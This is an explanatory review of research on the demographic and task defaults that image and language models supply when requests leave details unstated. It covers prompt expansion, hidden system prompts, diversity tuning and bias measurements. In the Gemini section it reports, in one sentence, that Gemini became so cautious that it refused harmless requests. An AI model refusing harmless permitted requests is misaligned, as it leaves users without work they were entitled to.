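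The 51 points probably overstate the effect of grammar. Several of the masculine words are rare or old-fashioned, such as German *Backfisch*, listed as meaning "teenage girl". That translation rules out men, while a model that hasn't learned the German word has little except its masculine article to indicate gender. Many other items, such as the words for "gossip", "perfume" and "ballet", do not refer to people. The list also contains grammatical mistakes, such as *un sage-femme* ("midwife"), which should be *une sage-femme*.

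Since these nouns have no counterpart of the other gender, the experiment doesn't test the generic masculine. But it suggests why image models don't reliably treat that form as neutral, because a masculine article can make a model more likely to draw a man even when the noun means something stereotypically female.

MAGBIG tests this more directly with paired occupation nouns, and models drew the generic masculine as partly generic. Feminine nouns produced almost only women, even for jobs associated with men, while masculine nouns produced both sexes in proportions that depended on the job. The masculine nouns still leaned male, as they do for human listeners. This difference between feminine and masculine nouns matches the asymmetry of "lioness" and "lion", and it is the best support for markedness in these audits.

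German plurals would provide a sharper test, since *Ärzte* covers a mixed group more easily than *Arzt* covers a woman. Klassert and colleagues requested groups of people in each occupation, using the masculine plural in German, but they pooled the results with those for indirect descriptions. The combined set was closer to an even split than the singular nouns in every model, but the pooled results don't show how much of that came from the plural.

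## How developers' hidden instructions fill the gaps

Audits of image models usually compare the typed request with the finished picture. In many systems, a language model processes the request before it reaches the image model. The language model follows a *system prompt*, instructions that the developer writes and the user normally never sees. In *prompt expansion*, it rewrites a short request into a detailed one before the image model generates the picture. A default that seems to come from the image model may therefore come from this earlier step.

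According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), when a ChatGPT user made a vague request, GPT-4 wrote a longer prompt for the image model, "filling in interesting details to generate a more compelling image".

### A cab driver with a weathered face

In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) print some expansions in full. They gave the names of 256 occupations to a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and had it write a detailed image prompt for each. "A cab driver" became more than 200 words about an experienced driver in a worn leather jacket and a vintage yellow New York taxi, with sunlight falling "on his weathered face". The language model had added the driver's sex, approximate age, clothing and city before any image was generated.

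The expansion never calls the driver a man, but it does use "his", probably because a long English description of one person is awkward without pronouns, while a three-word request needs none. The language model could have used "they", as it did for an accountant. In an alphabetical sample of seven other expansions, only the one for an agricultural scientist states the person's sex. Two others hint at it, since the accountant wears a tie and the actor's picture is supposed to include the name John Doe.

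Park and colleagues chose the cab driver, a home health aide and a credit analyst as examples of the problem. The language model made the aide and the analyst women. None of the three expansions mentions race, so the image model still has to supply it.

The cab driver's details fit one familiar type, as typicality predicts. They are less consistent with the first prediction, that models supply unmarked values. Writers mention that a taxi is vintage or that a face is weathered because most taxis and faces are not. A language model writing a vivid description will also tend to choose details worth mentioning, and developers encourage this. For example, the system prompt of SANA, an image model from 2024, gives "A cat sleeping" as a sample request and expands it into a small, fluffy white cat on a sunny windowsill among pots of red flowers. Prompt expansion can therefore add marked values for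 some attributes while leaving others, such as race, to the image model's defaults.

### With and without a system prompt

Some systems use a language model without having it write new text. In SANA and Qwen-Image, the language model processes the system prompt together with the user's request, and the image model works from the language model's internal representation of both. Qwen-Image's system prompt is a one-sentence instruction to give details such as colour, size and the positions of objects, and it doesn't mention people.

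To find out whether such instructions affect who appears in the pictures, Park and colleagues made 1,024 prompts, a quarter of them bare occupations. Others added a trait ("male cab driver") or a trait and an activity, and the last quarter were the expansions. Six models each drew ten pictures per prompt, and a revised version of the study adds two models. Another AI model labelled each person's apparent gender, age, ethnicity and build. For each attribute not stated in the prompt, the bias score is

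bias = ‖p − u‖ ÷ √(1 − 1/N)

N is the number of categories, p is the list of their shares in the ten pictures, and u is the list of equal shares. The score is 0 for equal shares and 1 when everyone falls into one category. With two genders, a 95–5 split scores 0.9. Ten pictures of male mechanics score 1, and so do ten pictures of female nurses, because the score measures how uniform the people are, not which category is most common. A model that chose each person's gender at random with equal odds would still average about 0.25, because ten random choices seldom split evenly.

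| System prompt | SANA, gender | SANA, all attributes | Qwen-Image, gender | Qwen-Image, all attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.906 | 0.876 | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| None | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.917 | 0.890 |
| FairPro | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.816 | 0.844 |

In Park and colleagues' tests, removing the default system prompt lowered the overall score by only about 0.01 in each model and slightly raised SANA's score for gender. These results support a much weaker claim than their conclusion that system prompts are a main cause of bias.

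The system prompt had a larger effect on the language model itself. When the researchers had it choose between sentences such as "He is a botanist" and "She is a botanist", removing the system prompt made 27% of the male-leaning occupations and 36% of the female-leaning ones neutral. When they had SANA's language model write descriptions under the default instructions, the gender in the text matched the gender in the pictures for 64% of the bare occupations. Some of those matches would occur by chance in a model that draws mostly one gender.

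FairPro, the remedy Park and colleagues propose, has the built-in language model consider which stereotypes a request might bring out and then write a new system prompt for that request. For "an accountant", the new prompt specifies people of various genders, ages and backgrounds. In SANA, FairPro reduced the more common gender's average share from about 95% to 89%, but it took about 1.6 seconds per request and made the pictures match their prompts slightly less well. A simpler version asked the language model for a fair system prompt without giving it the request or telling it to think about possible biases. This increased bias on bare occupations, raising the overall score from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA and from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image. Withholding only the request lowered the scores slightly, to 0.842 and 0.849.

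Prompt expansion had a clearer effect than the system prompt. Expanding the bare occupations raised Qwen-Image's score from 0.859 to 0.940, though SANA's fell slightly. With a second AI model as the judge, expansion raised the scores of all six original models. However, the researchers used the same expansion for all ten pictures of an occupation. If that text contains "his", all ten should show a man, even if the language model would have written "her" on the next try. A product that writes a new expansion for every request could produce more variety than these scores suggest.

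### Adding variety on purpose

A developer can also use the hidden step to counteract a default. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a change intended to make images reflect the diversity of the world's population when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

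OpenAI did not explain the method in its announcement. Researchers soon noticed that DALL-E 2 seemed to be adding "black" or "female" to some prompts, according to a news story listed in the AI Incident Database. A spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that OpenAI was modifying prompts. Both words name marked values. If the image model already supplied "white" and "male" by default, adding those words to other prompts would have been largely unnecessary.

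For DALL-E 3, OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from an early trial and found that the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. It then adjusted ChatGPT's instructions so that its expansions of users' requests would describe more diverse people. In OpenAI's tests, the original instructions scored 60.8, the adjusted instructions alone scored 64.0, and having a second language model revise the expansions scored up to 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because the extra revision step would have made the system slower and more complex.

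The rewriting also caused new errors. When a prompt described tiny potato kings in a palace built of golden potatoes, the expansion added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to the crowd of potato citizens. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the blurred background as well as his apparent ethnicity. A single added word can bring in other features of a familiar type, so a developer who changes one attribute may change several.

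### The Founding Fathers

Google added a feature to its Gemini app for generating images of people in early February 2024 and paused it about three weeks later. According to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024), Gemini had drawn racially diverse groups when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers and had added non-white people to pictures of the American Founding Fathers.

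Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the failure in a company blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning, he wrote, "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan did not say whether the tuning worked by rewriting prompts or in some other way. He also acknowledged that, separately, Gemini had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

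Gemini treated an unstated attribute as an open one. But "the Founding Fathers" refers to particular men whose portraits survive, so the phrase settles their race without mentioning it.

"German soldiers in 1943" is less clear-cut because it describes a category, and not every member was white. The German army had an Indian legion, for example. Without further information, a hearer will still picture white soldiers. By Levinson's I-principle, the hearer fills in what is normal for that army, not for people in general. "Someone walking a dog", another of Raghavan's examples, provides no such context.

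A system that only checks whether a prompt contains a word for race cannot tell these cases apart. Doing so also requires information about who the Founding Fathers were and what the user would expect them to look like. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) tests for this with requests such as "The founding fathers". DALL-E 3 drew people with the expected attributes 92% of the time, and its successor, 4o image generation, 97%. If a user explicitly asks for a historically inaccurate version, OpenAI expects the model to comply, just as a hearer drops an inference when the speaker contradicts it.

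### Measurements that developers publish

The same document contains OpenAI's most detailed published figures on demographic defaults. The 4o system draws pictures inside the chat model itself, whereas DALL-E 3 was a separate model that received prompts from ChatGPT. OpenAI tested both with requests such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", drawing 20 pictures for each. The results for requests about individuals were:

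| | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| People classified as male | 86% | 79% |
| People classified as white | 90% | 67% |
| Requests with both genders among the 20 pictures | 35% | 46% |
| Requests with more than one race among the 20 pictures | 52% | 85% |

The 86% for DALL-E 3 is surprising, because OpenAI reported in 2023 that the model favoured women. The earlier finding came from trial users' requests and the later one from test prompts, and OpenAI changed the system in between. The gender default may therefore depend on which requests a tester chooses. It also differs between models, as Balestrio found opposite defaults in two newer ones.

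The figures for 4o also show that its male majority varies by request. If the model drew women 21% of the time for every request, about 99% of the requests would have produced at least one man and one woman in 20 pictures. Only 46% did, and the rest produced 20 people of the same gender. Separate defaults for different kinds of people, as typicality and local markedness predict, would explain this better than one moderate male bias. OpenAI did not publish the results by request, so it is unclear whether the requests that produced only women were for jobs like nursing.

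OpenAI declined to name a "correct" balance of gender or race. It said the model should fill in details to suit the context and show a relevant range of possibilities instead of always choosing the most common demographics. It planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which would change the model's defaults and not just the prompts it receives.

OpenAI's more recent documents have no comparable figures. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, describes a new thinking mode that can search the web and reason about "a basic prompt" before drawing. This gives the system more opportunity to fill gaps, but the card's tests concern prohibited content and biological risks. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, also gives no figures for gender or racial defaults. The older models are no longer available for comparison, since The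 Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 would be retired on 12 May 2026.

### Which people a default should show

Adding variety requires deciding how much to add and what kind. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, all then at Google Research, set out the problem in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022). The sources of missing detail they list include "unmarked defaults", such as the assumption that people wear clothes even if the prompt doesn't mention any.

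Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways to handle an underspecified request. In "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture stays as vague as the words. The system might draw "a boss" as a stick figure, or from behind. In "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system produces a set of pictures that covers the possible interpretations, so the pictures of "a boss" show many different people. The first approach is of little use to someone who wants a realistic portrait. The second, they acknowledge, leaves open which possibilities belong in the set. Developers and researchers have since used several answers to that question.

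One option is to match real-world proportions. Pictures influence what people believe about the world, and a developer who follows employment statistics can defend the result without appealing to personal taste. But the developer must choose which population to match. In 2022 OpenAI said it aimed to reflect the world's population, and it used a firefighter as its example. Women are about half of the world's people but far fewer than half of its firefighters. For a picture of someone walking a dog, there may be no statistics to match. Matching also preserves existing inequalities, and a user who asks for one picture of an engineer will still usually get a man.

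Equal proportions require no statistics and are easy to check. Park and colleagues use them as the zero point of their bias score. However, the result depends on the list of groups. Park and colleagues use seven ethnic categories, one of which is "Asian", so equal shares would make one person in seven Asian. OpenAI's seven categories include East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, so equal shares would make three people in seven Asian. Native Americans would get a seventh of the pictures under the first list, but the second has no category for them.

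A third possibility is to follow the user's surroundings, which OpenAI calls its eventual goal. This is closest to what human hearers do, as with the Maidu word for "human being". It also works well for objects. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a man counting money in a car, where the banknotes, the licence plate and the position of the steering wheel all depend on the country. A mixture from several countries would be wrong everywhere, and the user's country is a reasonable guess. The same policy has a serious drawback for pictures of people. Where 95% of the population belongs to one group, local defaults would leave everyone else out of most pictures, including those made for users from the missing groups. The system also needs to know where the user is, which may have nothing to do with the picture they want.

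Showing variety across a set requires the fewest assumptions about what the user meant. It fits when "a nurse" means "any nurse will do", and users can pick the picture they prefer. But no set of reasonable size can include everyone. The categories that Park and colleagues use for gender, age, ethnicity and build allow 168 combinations, so a set of four pictures leaves out at least 164. Someone has to choose which four to show, and varying the set doesn't help when the user needs only one picture.

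The best target therefore depends on the detail and on how many pictures the user will see. Local defaults make sense for banknotes and steering wheels, as does a varied set for people when the context leaves their identity open. For a single portrait, every target favours somebody, but a developer can vary the choice from one request to the next or have the system ask the user. Asking takes time and may annoy a user who has no preference.

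## What language models write when identity is left unstated

Unlike a portrait, a story can leave a character's gender open. When a request doesn't state the gender, a language model can supply one, use a neutral pronoun such as "they" or "it", or avoid pronouns by repeating the character's name.

For *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024) asked chatbots in spring 2023 for sketches of someone who was bullied in high school and was called Riley, a common name for both boys and girls. Of the 197 sketches, 90 called Riley "they", 43 "he" and 12 "she", while 52 used almost no pronouns. The choice depended mostly on the tool. Nearly all the sketches with "he" or "she" came from Google's Bard, while ChatGPT mostly wrote "they". One mode of Microsoft's Bing avoided pronouns to the point of writing "Rileyself".

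Describing a gender default in text therefore requires measuring both how often the model states a gender and, when it does, which gender it states.

### Talking animals

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, measured both with stories about animals. They gave six models a line in which an animal says, for example, "I must go to the river", followed by "Upon arriving", and asked for up to three sentences. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the destination was a farm, kitchen, river or store. Each model completed each combination 50 times at each of two or three temperature settings, which produced 23,800 stories in total. The researchers then used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal. Its results matched their manual labels in about 95% of the 200 stories they checked.

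The animal was male in 40.6% of the stories, "it" in 38.2% and female in 2.2%. In the remaining 19%, the model just repeated the noun, as in "the pig". Temperature and destination made little difference overall, but the models varied widely. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| | No gender stated | Male | Female | Female share where gender is stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
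| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The human figures come from *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data-journalism project that Walsh led for The Pudding. In an online survey, 1,327 people completed nearly the same line, in which the destination was always the river. Most were readers of the site, and more were women than men.

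The project also recorded the gender of more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books. Of these, 66.1% were "he", 31.3% "she" and 2.6% neither. The books almost always state a gender, probably in part because a book has more room for pronouns than three sentences do. Among characters with a stated gender, females made up 32% in the books, 25% in the survey and 5% in the models' stories. The models had a much stronger male default than the human writing they presumably learned from.

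That default also depended on the animal. About 44% of the cats with a stated gender were female, and these cats made up slightly more than half of the 513 female characters. The share was about 1% for dogs and lower still for bears, with 8 females in 3,400 stories.

English vocabulary offers a rough test of local markedness that can be applied before looking at the stories. English has a special word for a male cat ("tomcat") and a male duck ("drake"), but for a female bear ("she-bear"), wolf ("she-wolf") and fox ("vixen"). In the children's books, cats and ducks were more often female, while bears, wolves and foxes were more often male. In the models' stories, too, cats were female more often than bears were. Local markedness predicts these differences between animals, but a general male default does not. The general default still matters, since even the models' cats were male slightly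 more often than female.

### Whether neutral wording erases female characters

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral wording to counteract the models' known gender bias, but argue that it is a poor remedy because it can remove female characters while leaving many male ones. Their suspicion remains a hypothesis because, as Walsh told the University of Washington (2026), researchers can only examine most of these models "from the outside". A simpler explanation for some of the neutral wording is that "it" is an ordinary English pronoun for an animal. People left the animal's gender unstated in nearly half of their own stories.

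The fairest comparison uses only the river stories, since the river was the only destination people were shown. In those stories, the models' animals were female 2.8% of the time, compared with 13.4% for people. The models' animals were also male less often, at 31.6% compared with 39.8%.

Two differences contributed to the models' lower share of female animals, which was 2.8% compared with 13.4% in the human stories. The models stated a gender in only 34.4% of the river stories, while people did so in 53.2%. With the human ratio of males to females, that lower rate alone would have reduced the female share from 13.4% to 8.7%. The rest of the fall, from 8.7% to 2.8%, comes from the models' stronger male default when they did state a gender.

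Comparing the models also weakens the case against neutrality. OLMo 3 was the most neutral, but it had the second-highest share of female characters and a female-to-male ratio close to the human one. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and almost never wrote a female character. Mistral fits the argument better, since it wrote many neutral animals and only nine females in 4,200 stories, all of them cats.

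The case for neutral wording is based on studies of readers. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, cite a 2017 French survey that asked people to name a celebrity. They named women more often when the question used gender-neutral or inclusive wording than when it used the masculine. Experiments in German had similar results. If a model would otherwise write "he", neutral wording probably makes readers more likely to imagine a woman.

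But those studies compared neutral wording with masculine wording, not with stories in which some characters are female. A reader who learns only that "the bear" went to the river may still picture a male. Most survey participants who gave the bear a gender made it male, although nothing in the line they completed suggested a gender. Neutral wording therefore leaves the choice to the reader, whose default may be the same as the model's. It also did little for characters who are neither male nor female. The models used "they" for a single animal only twice, while about 3% of people did.

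A chatbot that treats men and women identically can still default to stereotypically male jobs. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) compared career essays written with a deliberately biased chatbot and a neutral one. The biased chatbot recommended stereotypically female jobs for 93.5% of the female subjects. The neutral one recommended stereotypically male jobs for 67.5% of the women and 67.5% of the men, and almost never recommended a stereotypically female job for anyone.

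### Love stories

Sexual orientation provides a clearer example of an unmarked value. People say "gay wedding" but seldom "straight wedding". Gillespie tested this with two of his five prompts, which he sent 50 times each to ChatGPT, Bard and two modes of Bing. One asked for a story in which two people meet, fall in love and live happily ever after, with a name and a job for each and a hobby they share.

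Of 198 love stories, one was about a same-sex couple. Another 177 were definitely about a man and a woman, and 20 probably were, judging by the names. The second prompt, about a couple whose parents object to their marriage, also produced one same-sex couple in 200 stories. That was the only story in which the parents objected to the couple's sexuality.

The first two predictions hold here, since the models supplied the unmarked value more often than it occurs in life. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, confirmed the excess on a much larger scale. In the romance stories that models wrote for the study, fewer than 3% of the couples were anything other than a man and a woman, and each kind of same-sex or non-binary couple appeared far less often than American census figures imply. However, these results can't show whether models choose the unmarked value because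 it is unmarked or because it is common in their training text. If 97% of the couples in that text are heterosexual, later training that even mildly favors common outputs would nearly eliminate the rest.

The characters' jobs are more informative because the models departed from what is common. Of 376 jobs in Gillespie's love stories, all but seven were white-collar, although millions of people drive vans, stack shelves and work in factories. The lovers were architects, librarians, bakers and writers, as in a television romance. Of the librarians, 68 were women and 5 were men, while 41 of the software engineers were men and 7 were women. Typicality predicts details like these, which fit together into one familiar type. But the type is typical of love stories rather than of people in general, so Rosch's method would need a question about the typical hero of a love story.

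The holidays in Gillespie's study follow the same pattern. His prompts asked for the disapproving parents to argue with the couple at a family gathering on an important holiday. Of the 154 stories that named the holiday, 139 were set on Thanksgiving, and none were set on a holiday outside the American and Christian calendars. He sent every prompt in English from his own account in the United States, so the tools may have inferred his location.

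A user can override these defaults by asking for something else. When Gillespie requested a story about two men in love, he always got one. He objects that a user who doesn't ask sees only one story and can't know that 197 others would have been nearly the same.

### Star students and struggling students

Race is harder to measure in text, because a story can leave it out. Shieh and colleagues inferred it from first names. They collected 500,000 very short stories from five models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, using 100 prompts about school, work and relationships in the United States. They looked up each name in Florida's voter records, where 27 million people state their race. If 75% of the Sarahs in the records are white, each Sarah in a story counts as 0.75 of a white character and 0.25 of a character from other groups.

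In stories with no difference in power between the characters, 71% to 84% of the characters counted as white, depending on the model and topic, compared with 59% of the population in the 2021 census. The true excess may be larger, because this method would score a model that named every character Sarah as only 75% white, although most readers would probably picture a white woman every time.

Women and girls were slightly overrepresented, at 1.07 times their share of the population, contrary to the general male default. Non-binary characters appeared at about a tenth of their share of the population.

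Half of the prompts gave two characters unequal roles, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. The names then changed dramatically. These are the counts for three common names in the school stories:

| | Student with no contrasting role | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |

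There were 75,000 stories of each kind, so the struggling student was called Maria in nearly one story in five. A single default for all characters can't produce this reversal. Local markedness could explain it if whiteness is unmarked for a star student but not for a struggling one. Typicality could also explain it if the models have learned a stereotype of who struggles at school. Counting how often writers mention the race of each kind of student would help to distinguish these two explanations, but nobody has done it.

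The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. In the example prompts that Shieh and colleagues print, the word "American" describes only the more powerful character, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". A human reader could reasonably infer that the other student is not American, because there is otherwise little reason to call only one of them American. Some stories fit that inference. In one, Maria has just moved from Mexico and struggles in a Spanish class, and in another, Ahmed is a foreign student from Cairo.

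That inference can't explain every case. In the workplace stories, Jamal, a name held mostly by Black Americans, appeared 154 times in the weaker role and once in the stronger one. Repeating the experiment with "American" attached to both characters, or to neither, would show how much of the effect depends on that word.

### Women at work

Another of Gillespie's prompts asked for a story about somebody who faces discrimination at work, then goes home and cooks a favourite meal. The main character was a woman in 195 of 200 stories, whereas a general male default would predict mostly men. The result fits a local default, since people often associate workplace discrimination with women. The cooking may also have contributed, but Gillespie did not test the two parts of the prompt separately.

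The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write short life stories about workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt didn't state the worker's gender, women made up a larger share of the workers in the stories than in the American workforce, except in the most heavily male occupations.

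Each stage of training strengthened this tendency. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was female were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote about women half the time, the model after reinforcement learning would do so 76% of the time. Part of the first increase, but not the later ones, may come from the prompts, because the base model had to continue a first-person text while the later versions followed an instruction.

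The training data do not explain the change. Gadhia and colleagues examined the 2.1 million examples used for fine-tuning and found only 7.7% more female words than male ones. The examples associated most of the 15 occupations with men more often than with women. Counting who appears with which word predicted image models' defaults fairly well, but it would have predicted the wrong direction here.

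Neither version of markedness fully accounts for these results. A general male default predicts the wrong overall direction. Local markedness correctly predicts that the most heavily male jobs will differ from the rest, and the base model's occupational stereotypes did survive the later training. But local markedness doesn't predict an excess of women in majority-male jobs. *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, a 2025 study of stories from ten models about 106 occupations, describes this combination in its title.

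Later training may have shifted gender in a direction developers wanted, or done so as a side effect. A correction for one attribute in one kind of story may not carry over to other attributes or other kinds of story. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have paid more attention to doctors and flight attendants than to bears. The results for OLMo 3 are consistent with that expectation. When it gave an animal a gender, it chose male 78% of the time, while a version of the same size leaned towards women when writing about workers. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gender gap of only about 2% across occupations, but gaps of more than 10% between ethnic groups.

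### What changes when a request names a group

The reverse experiment is to state an identity and see what the model adds. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 descriptions, covering every combination of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders.

To find the words that distinguished descriptions of Asian women, they compared each word's odds of appearing in them with its odds in descriptions of white people, and then with its odds in descriptions of men. The calculation accounted for rare words varying more by chance. A word counted only if it was more common in descriptions of Asian women by at least 1.96 standard errors in both comparisons. "Petite", "delicate" and "silky" met this threshold. For Black women, the words included "strength" and "resilience".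 For non-binary people, they were largely about gender itself, such as "identity" and "norms".

Some of this is a reasonable response to the prompt, since a user who mentions a character's ethnicity may well want it to matter. But the prompts for white men also named their race and gender, and the models responded differently. Words such as "culture", "heritage" and "proud" set several other groups apart from white people. In short stories, apart from words for the groups themselves, the only distinctive words for the supposedly unmarked groups were "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and women of colour were often "determined" and had "worked hard".

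This method can't identify a default, because Cheng and colleagues decided beforehand that "white" and "man" were the unmarked values. The results are also old, since the models wrote the descriptions in December 2022 and May 2023. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) still applies the method, to children's stories, by changing only the gender of the child who will receive the story.

More women appeared when gender was left open, but when Gadhia and colleagues stated the worker's gender, OLMo 3's stories about women gained less variety than its stories about men. Each later version of the model wrote more varied stories about men than the base model had. For women, the gain was less than half as large after fine-tuning and too small to distinguish from zero after the later stages.

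In *QueerGen*, Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026) tested sentences that state no identity separately from sentences that name a majority group, so they did not have to assume that the two are equivalent. They wrote 100 sentences with a missing last word, such as "The neighbor is very good at", and made 3,000 variants by adding each of 30 identity words to every sentence. Twenty of the words named queer identities, such as "lesbian" or "transgender", and ten named others, such as "heterosexual" or "cisgender". Fourteen models supplied the missing word, and software scored the results for positive or negative tone, social respect, toxicity and variety.

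Adding "heterosexual" to sentences about "the neighbor" often changed the results, which suggests that the phrase alone did not simply mean a heterosexual neighbour to these models. In 11 of the 14 models, sentences without any identity word scored highest for positive social respect. Naming the majority identity is itself unusual, and it affected the models' output much as specifying white users changed the sofas that image models generated.

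BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019, showed the clearest disadvantage for queer identities, giving queer subjects the most negative completions. The GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models often reversed the pattern for toxicity, with higher scores for sentences that had no identity word. Sosto and colleagues suggest that safety training makes newer models more careful when a prompt mentions a sensitive identity. If so, these models would answer unmarked requests less carefully.

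These scores are weak evidence about defaults because they measure the tone of one word, not whom the model described. The non-queer identity words also include rare terms such as "allosexual", so some scores may reflect the word's unfamiliarity. Sosto and colleagues also found that, among each model's five most likely completions, less biased alternatives often ranked just below the first.

### Masculine nouns in French answers

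In English, a model can write about students or sellers in general without indicating gender. This is harder in French because most nouns for people have a masculine and a feminine form. Doyen and Todirascu measured how often models use the generic masculine in answers to everyday questions.

They first compiled a list of 16,652 French nouns for people. They then took 232,570 pairs of instructions and answers from four collections, two written by people and two written by language models or with their help, and removed any that might concern a particular man. For example, they discarded instructions with a personal name, a phrase like "my neighbour" or the question word *qui* ("who"). They kept 10,000 of the instructions that contained no generic masculine. A second set consisted of 4,556 instructions that contained one.

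Six models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, answered both sets. Some nouns, such as *facteur* ("postman" or "factor"), only sometimes refer to people, so GPT-4o mini checked each noun in context to exclude other uses. Its judgments closely matched those of two human annotators.

On average, 27.57% of the answers to the first set contained a generic masculine, compared with 78.55% for the second. The difference arises largely because many questions in the first set call for no mention of people, rather than because models copy the user's wording. Among the first-set answers that did mention people, 69% to 76% contained a generic masculine even though the question had none.

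Copying did have some effect. Generic masculines rose from about 56% of all nouns for people in the first set to 79% in the second, while neutral nouns such as *personne* ("person") fell from roughly 16% to 7%. Forms that explicitly include women, such as *il ou elle* ("he or she"), made up less than 1% in both sets. Llama used them most, sometimes incorrectly. No model used newer pronouns such as *iel* except to explain them.

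The models were not clearly worse than people. In one collection of human answers, fewer answers contained a generic masculine than in any model's output, but the other collection was similar to the models. Masculine nouns made up 61% and 65% of the nouns for people in the two human collections, slightly more than in the models' output. The models had apparently learned normal French usage.

A general male default fits the grammatical form here better than local markedness does, because French grammar prescribes the masculine for nurses and engineers alike. But the masculine form does not show that the models' text refers specifically to men. A writer, human or machine, may use *les étudiants* for students of any gender, and the form may still affect how readers picture them. In a 2008 experiment that Doyen and Todirascu describe, English speakers who read about a group of beauticians or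 politicians pictured the gender they associated with the job. French and German speakers, who read masculine plurals, tended to picture men even for jobs they associated with women.

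## What language models assume when a task leaves requirements open

People who ask for a product description seldom say how long it should be, who will read it or whether it may mention a rival's product. The model has to settle these task requirements, just as it has to settle a person's unstated attributes. But users are more likely to have a particular answer in mind for a task requirement. Any nurse will do for many pictures of "a nurse", but a program that returns a different number from the one the user needed is useless to them, even if the request allowed both.

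### Requirements that models met unasked

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied the prompts that developers write for software built on language models. Such a prompt has to work for many different inputs. The researchers assembled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some requirements came from published prompts. Three people chose the rest from candidates that a language model generated, either by listing what could go wrong or by finding faults in other models' answers.

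Each test prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements and left out the other ten. The selection rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A short program or a second language model then checked the answers against all 20. These checks agreed with human judgements 95.6% of the time.

Across GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, leaving out a requirement lowered the share of answers that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. But in 41.1% of cases, at least 98% of answers met the unstated requirement. The 41.1% figure excludes weaker defaults, such as a requirement that 90% of answers met.

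| Requirements | Number | Met unasked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 41.1% |
| About format | 5 | 70.7% |
| From existing prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| From other sources | 39 | about 28% |
| Applying to every input | 36 | about 53% |
| Applying only in some cases | 24 | 22.9% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the others and show how much the headline number depends on the choice of requirements. The researchers found 25 of the 60 requirements by looking for faults in models' answers, so it is not surprising that other models failed to meet them without being asked. A list taken entirely from developers' prompts would have produced 65.2%.

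The low figure for conditional requirements may still overstate how often models met them when they applied, because the checker also counted a requirement as met whenever it did not apply. For example, one requirement was to warn travellers about weather that could affect their plans. A model that never mentioned the weather would still pass on every question where weather was irrelevant.

### Whether these requirements are conventional

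Models often began with a summary or avoided special characters without being told to. Yang and colleagues suggest that such preferences are nearly universal and that developers build them in during later training. If a convention is the unmarked value for a task, this behavior fits the first prediction, that models supply the unmarked value. But the category contains only five requirements, and nobody measured how often human writers follow them.

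Some of the other requirements hardly go beyond the request, so a model can meet them just by understanding it. For example, an explanation of code should "explain the purpose of the code", and a product description should highlight the product's features. At the other extreme, one travel requirement calls for a safety section for solo travellers, which a family planning a holiday would not expect.

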